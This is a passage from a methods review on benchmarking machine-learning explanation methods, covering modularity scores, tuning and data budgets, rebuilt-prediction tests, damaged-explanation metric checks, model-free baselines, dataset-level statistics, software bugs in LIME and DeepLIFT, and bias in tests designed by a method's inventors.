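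Pruning can also change the modularity score without changing the modules. In Moradi's linear design with a correlation of 0.5 inside modules, the default similarity is 0.72 within a module and 0.64 between modules. With two modules of three features each, the correct division has a modularity of −0.07. If each feature keeps links only to its two most similar features, every link between the modules disappears and the same division scores 0.50. Modularity can help to choose between divisions of one network, but not between networks.

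### Module counts, tuning and data

Other measures can also favour a method for reasons unrelated to the quality of its modules. Removal tests, for example, favour a method that returns five large modules over one that returns twenty small ones. A fair comparison uses the same number and sizes of modules for all methods, or reports the scores over a range of module counts. Gao and Sun did something similar for pairs by cutting a competing ranking to the length of the LENS list.

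Tuning can matter as much as the choice of method. *ORACLE* (Kim, Choi and colleagues, 2025) introduces a method that divides each feature's range into bins and estimates interactions on the resulting grid. On a dataset of aerofoil noise, its ranking of feature pairs scored 0.98 out of 1 with five bins per feature and 0.88 with seven. A competing method run only at its default setting could lose by a similar margin because nobody tuned it. Each method should therefore get the same number of tuning trials, on rows that the final test does not use, since testing a method on the data used to tune it is circular.

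The amount of data each method gets can reverse a result. Oh found that interaction scores varied less between repeated runs for Oh's method than for k-SII, with coefficients of variation of 0.27 and 0.31. But in the benchmark, Oh's method used 200 background rows and k-SII used only 100. Oh also found that the coefficient of variation for Oh's method is roughly inversely proportional to the square root of the number of rows. If the same holds for k-SII, using 200 rows would lower its coefficient to about 0.22, below that of Oh's method.

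### Rebuilding the model's predictions

In *Evaluating Explanation Methods by the Predictors They Induce*, Selbæk and Hammer (September 2026) compare explanations indirectly. They turn each explanation into a predictor and measure how well the predictor reproduces the model's output on rows that the explanation has not used.

Partial dependence is the simplest case because it gives one curve per feature. To rebuild the prediction for a row, Selbæk and Hammer take the value of each curve at that row's feature value and add these to the average prediction. In the house table with the 400,000 price, the average is 250,000 if all four kinds of house are equally common. A big house adds 75,000 and a good location adds 50,000, so the rebuilt price of a big house in a good location is 375,000. All four rebuilt prices are wrong by 25,000, which gives an *R*² of 0.93, and the interaction accounts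 for the remaining 7% of the variance.

The study compares partial dependence with three other methods. Accumulated local effects (ALE) also gives curves, but builds them from small changes within narrow ranges of a feature, which avoids unrealistic combinations of values. SHAP gives separate attributions for each row, so Selbæk and Hammer sort the rows into 20 bins by the feature's value and average the attributions in each bin to get a curve. LIME fits a small linear model around each row. Selbæk and Hammer multiply the model's slopes by the features' distances from their means, then bin the results as for SHAP.

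The procedure fits only the overall level, because a flexible model trained on the explanations could learn relationships that the explanations do not contain, and the explanation method would be wrongly credited with them. Selbæk and Hammer also warn against predicting a new row by averaging the SHAP totals of nearby rows. The model's prediction fixes each row's total, so invented attributions with the same totals would score equally well. Moradi's compression test has the same weakness, since every grouping of features preserves the total.

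### A ranking that depends on the data

Selbæk and Hammer used 13 real datasets, 9 synthetic designs and 4 kinds of model. The table gives averages over the real datasets. For the "rescaled" column, they multiplied each curve by a fitted constant.

| Explanation | *R*² with original curves | *R*² with rescaled curves |
|---|---|---|
| SHAP | 0.798 | 0.823 |
| ALE | 0.713 | 0.806 |
| Partial dependence | 0.702 | 0.805 |
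| LIME | 0.540 | 0.762 |

With the original curves, SHAP beat partial dependence by 0.096 on average and did better on 12 of the 13 datasets. SHAP did worse on all five synthetic designs with independent features, by an average of 0.005. This agrees with the theorem described earlier. When features are independent, partial dependence gives the best additive approximation, so SHAP can only match it or add noise. Real features are usually dependent, so the theorem usually doesn't apply to real data. A benchmark with only independent features, such as F1 to F10, could therefore rank these two methods in the opposite order from a benchmark on real data.

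Rescaling reduced SHAP's lead from 0.096 to 0.018, which suggests that the partial dependence curves mostly had the right shape but the wrong height. Selbæk and Hammer suggest, without having tested it, that this is because partial dependence queries the model at unrealistic combinations of values, where smooth models such as neural networks can give exaggerated predictions. In synthetic data with correlations of 0.85, rescaling improved the *R*² of partial dependence by 59% for neural networks but only 4% for random forests, whose predictions stay within the range of the training targets. They estimate that leaving the curves unscaled lowers *R*² by 1% to 2% on typical real data, but their own averages suggest a larger loss, since rescaling improved partial dependence by 15%.

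Binning could have given SHAP an unfair advantage, because the curves from partial dependence and ALE do not need it. To check this, Selbæk and Hammer binned the model's own predictions without applying any explanation method. The resulting curves scored 0.781, below those from SHAP, ALE and partial dependence. However, this control used rescaled curves, so it does not directly test SHAP's larger lead with the original curves. Selbæk and Hammer also excluded a dataset on which partial dependence failed so badly for one model that the result dominated the averages. Including it would probably have increased SHAP's lead.

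The test only adds up curves for single features, so it cannot reward a method for finding interactions. If the model is *x*₁*x*₂, with independent features that average zero, both partial dependence curves are flat and the score is zero, even for a method that correctly reports {*x*₁, *x*₂}. Selbæk and Hammer consider adding surfaces for pairs of features, but the number of pairs grows with the square of the number of features, and choosing which pairs to keep would reintroduce fitting into the test.

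A tester could score a set of reported modules by using one joint surface per module and measuring how much of the model's variance the surfaces reproduce together. For the model *x*₁*x*₂ + *x*₃ + *x*₄, with independent features of mean 0 and variance 1, the surfaces for {*x*₁, *x*₂} and {*x*₃, *x*₄} reproduce all of the variance, while those for {*x*₁, *x*₃} and {*x*₂, *x*₄} reproduce only two thirds. A single module with all four features would also score perfectly, so the comparison would have to fix the sizes of the modules.

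### Damaging explanations on purpose

Selbæk and Hammer also tested the metrics that researchers use to judge explanations. A useful metric should give a damaged explanation a worse score than the original. They added random noise to the curves, with a standard deviation of 0.5, 1 or 2 times each curve's amplitude. In a fourth version, they shuffled each curve's values across the feature's range. Shuffling keeps all the effect sizes but destroys their connection to the feature's values, so an effect that belonged to young drivers might appear at age 70.

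The table shows how often each metric scored the intact explanation above the damaged one, averaged over the 13 real datasets. Guessing would give 0.50.

| Metric | What it measures | Noise of 0.5 | Noise of 2 | Shuffled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faithfulness correlation | Whether removing features changes the output in line with their attributions | 0.940 | 0.994 | 0.998 |
| Rebuilt predictions | *R*² between the rebuilt and actual predictions | 0.932 | 0.981 | 0.995 |
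| Max-sensitivity | How little the explanation changes when the input changes slightly | 0.957 | 0.961 | 0.956 |
| Infidelity | How well attributions predict the effect of small random changes to the input | 0.757 | 0.962 | 0.347 |
| Sparseness | How unequal the attributions are | 0.368 | 0.364 | 0.291 |
| Complexity | How few features the attributions are concentrated on | 0.341 | 0.338 | 0.283 |

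Faithfulness correlation and the rebuilt predictions both detected the damage reliably, and the difference between them was not statistically significant. Infidelity detected noise but gave the shuffled explanation the better score in about two thirds of cases. Selbæk and Hammer suggest that infidelity mainly responds to the size of attributions, which shuffling preserves. That would explain why the shuffled explanation scored better in about half of cases, but not in two thirds.

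Complexity and sparseness usually favoured the damaged explanation. Both scores improve when an explanation is concentrated on a few features, even if it is completely wrong, and noise tends to make explanations look more concentrated by inflating a few attributions.

Max-sensitivity did well, probably because noise and shuffling make the curves jagged. It would not detect every curve being turned upside down, which would reverse all of the explanation's claims without making it more sensitive to small changes. The result therefore applies only to the kinds of damage tested. Selbæk and Hammer add that the metrics might rank differently if the attributions were damaged before being turned into curves.

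### Swapping members between modules

The same test could check the measures that researchers use for modules. Swapping features between planted modules would damage them without changing their number or sizes. For two planted modules of ten features each, the Adjusted Rand Index shows how quickly the swaps destroy the structure.

| Features swapped from each module | Adjusted Rand Index |
|---|---|
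| 0 | 1.00 |
| 1 | 0.62 |
| 2 | 0.32 |
| 3 | 0.11 |
| 5 | −0.06 |

At most five swaps make sense here, because further swaps begin to restore the original modules, and ten swaps only exchange the two modules' names.

The tester would then check whether an indirect measure also gets worse. In the earlier boundary test on *x*₁*x*₂ + *x*₃ + *x*₄, swapping *x*₂ and *x*₃ raises the average ablation drop per module from 1.5 to 2, so a benchmark that rewards large drops would score the damaged modules higher. The total of the modules' SHAP scores stays the same. Of these three measures, only the interaction between the modules reveals the damage, by changing from 0 to −1.

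As with matched random groups, the swapped features should have similar individual importance. Swapping two irrelevant features would be uninformative. On real data, a swap might correct a mistake in the original modules, so a measure should first pass the test on planted modules.

### Baselines that ignore the model

Comparing sophisticated methods only with one another can hide that they all do badly. Clark, Wilming and Haufe (2023), in *XAI-TRIS*, tested 16 methods for explaining image classifiers against four baselines that do not use the classifier: two edge-detection filters, random values and the image itself.

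The images showed T-shaped and L-shaped blocks on a noisy background, so the correct explanation was the pixels that form the blocks. In one task, the blocks appeared in random positions and orientations. In another, the class depended on whether the two blocks had the same or opposite brightness, which is a pure interaction. Clark and colleagues explained only classifiers with at least 80% accuracy. When the background was smooth noise, the Laplace filter, a simple edge filter, outperformed nearly all the explanation methods on both tasks. No explanation method was best across all the tasks and classifiers.

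The filter probably succeeded because the blocks had much sharper edges than the smooth background. It found what was visible in the image, without any information about what the classifier used. Clark and colleagues acknowledge that the blocks in the first task stood out more than objects usually do. Their answer key also describes the data rather than the classifier, so an explanation would lose points for correctly reporting that a classifier used a background pixel to correct for noise.

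Feature modules need baselines that are also groups of features, including random groups of matching sizes, clusters based on raw correlations, and a single group of all features. The single group beat every method on the surgery images in the FIX benchmark. Simple predictors are also useful for comparison. In the study by Selbæk and Hammer, a linear model of the raw features predicted the real outcomes of the classification tasks with an AUROC of 0.883. This was higher than the predictors rebuilt from ALE (0.870) and LIME (0.845), and only slightly lower than those rebuilt from partial dependence (0.890) and SHAP (0.895).

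### Datasets and runs

Repeated runs on one dataset do not provide independent evidence about how a method performs on others. With 13 real datasets, four kinds of model and 20 random splits, Selbæk and Hammer had 1,040 results per explanation method. But the splits of a dataset share most of their training rows, and the four models use the same data, so Selbæk and Hammer averaged the results within each dataset and compared methods using 13 values per method. If all the variation came from differences between datasets, treating the 1,040 results as independent would make the standard error about nine times too small.

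A paired test across datasets finds no significant difference between partial dependence and ALE (p = 0.78). Their 95% intervals over repeated splits, 0.695 to 0.709 and 0.706 to 0.720, barely overlap, which suggests a difference, but these intervals measure only how much the results change when the same data are split again.

Selbæk and Hammer did not apply this rule everywhere. They report a correlation of 0.12 between their metric and infidelity, with a p-value of about 10⁻¹⁴ that they calculated as if thousands of related results were independent. They label this part of the analysis exploratory.

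Each synthetic design counts as one unit of analysis, however many times it is run. Gao and Sun's 20 runs on the sparse design show how reliably LENS finds three interactions in one formula, but they are not evidence from 20 different formulas.

### Software errors

An apparent difference between methods may come from a programming mistake. When the standard LIME software explains a regression model, it stores two copies of its slopes with opposite signs, and the obvious copy to use has the wrong signs. Using it reverses every explanation, and LIME then scores worse than a constant guess. Selbæk and Hammer caught this error during development. They now automatically check that LIME returns a positive slope on a test model whose output is known to increase with one feature.

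The same problem could explain a result in *Beyond feature attribution*, where Oh reports a correlation of −0.60 between LIME and SHAP on the insurance data and presents it as a conflict that the new method resolves. Oh's other paper removes the signs by comparing absolute values on the same data, and finds a rank correlation of 0.83. Other differences between the two analyses could also have contributed to the gap.

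Lee and colleagues used one of their hand-built networks to find a different error. Some of the network's features add the same amount to the score of every class, so they cannot affect the predicted probabilities and should get no attribution. On this test, the widely used Captum library's version of DeepLIFT, a method that traces contributions backwards through a network, had an average error of 62.9 because it applied a normalization step to the wrong layer. Moving the step to the right layer reduced the error to zero. On trained networks, the faulty version had an error of only 0.002, so a benchmark with trained networks alone would probably have missed the problem.

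Testing a second implementation, as Gao and Sun did for the H-statistic, is another safeguard.

### Tests designed by a method's inventors

People who introduce a method usually also choose its tests. Kim and colleagues evaluate ORACLE, which approximates a functional ANOVA, against the pairwise parts of the functional ANOVA. In their synthetic test, five features each take the value +1 or −1, and the true function contains only main effects and products of two features. ORACLE fits a formula of exactly this form, and Kim and colleagues prove that it must recover the interactions if the model has learned the function. They call this setting its "home-ground regime". Success in this test confirms that ORACLE works as designed, but provides little evidence of how it compares with other methods.

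ORACLE also ranked pairs more accurately than five SHAP-based methods on two real datasets. The answer key was again the functional ANOVA, whereas SHAP-based methods estimate a different kind of interaction. The SHAP-based methods also had a fixed sampling budget, and Kim and colleagues acknowledge that other settings might narrow the gap. A simpler variant of ORACLE, which averages the predictions for each pair of features separately, follows the definition of the answer key even more closely. It scored 0.99 on the aerofoil data, compared with 0.91 for the full method. Kim and colleagues also report that ORACLE was less competitive on features extracted from images and text, and that SHAP-based methods sometimes did slightly better on a measure of how useful the selected pairs would be for interventions.

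Oh's paper on individual predictions reports that its method detects interacting pairs slightly less precisely than k-SII, and recommends existing methods for that task. *Beyond feature attribution* uses five similar test functions but reaches a more favourable conclusion. It mainly compares its method with SHAP and LIME attributions, which are not designed to report interactions separately. The paper calls a direct comparison of scores with these methods "fundamentally inappropriate", but also presents such a comparison as evidence that its own method is superior.

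The choice of comparison method also affected the test of whether a feature substitutes for another or blocks it. Interaction values alone cannot distinguish the two cases, so a comparison with them was bound to favour Oh's labels. Oh therefore also applied the labelling rule to k-SII values, with the attributions of the other features added. This raised the overall accuracy of k-SII from about 0.50 to between 0.88 and 0.91, slightly above the 0.86 to 0.88 of Oh's method. The advantage of Oh's labels came from the labelling rule, which works with either method's values.

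Tests by competitors can reveal weaknesses that a method's inventors missed. DIAMOND controlled false discoveries on F1 to F10, but Gao and Sun found that it reported false pairs on null designs when they tested it against their own method, LENS. They also designed those tests and chose the threshold for LENS. Independent organizers with hidden test data, as in the DREAM challenge, remove this conflict of interest. Where that is impractical, each team can contribute a design, and the benchmark can report results for each design separately.
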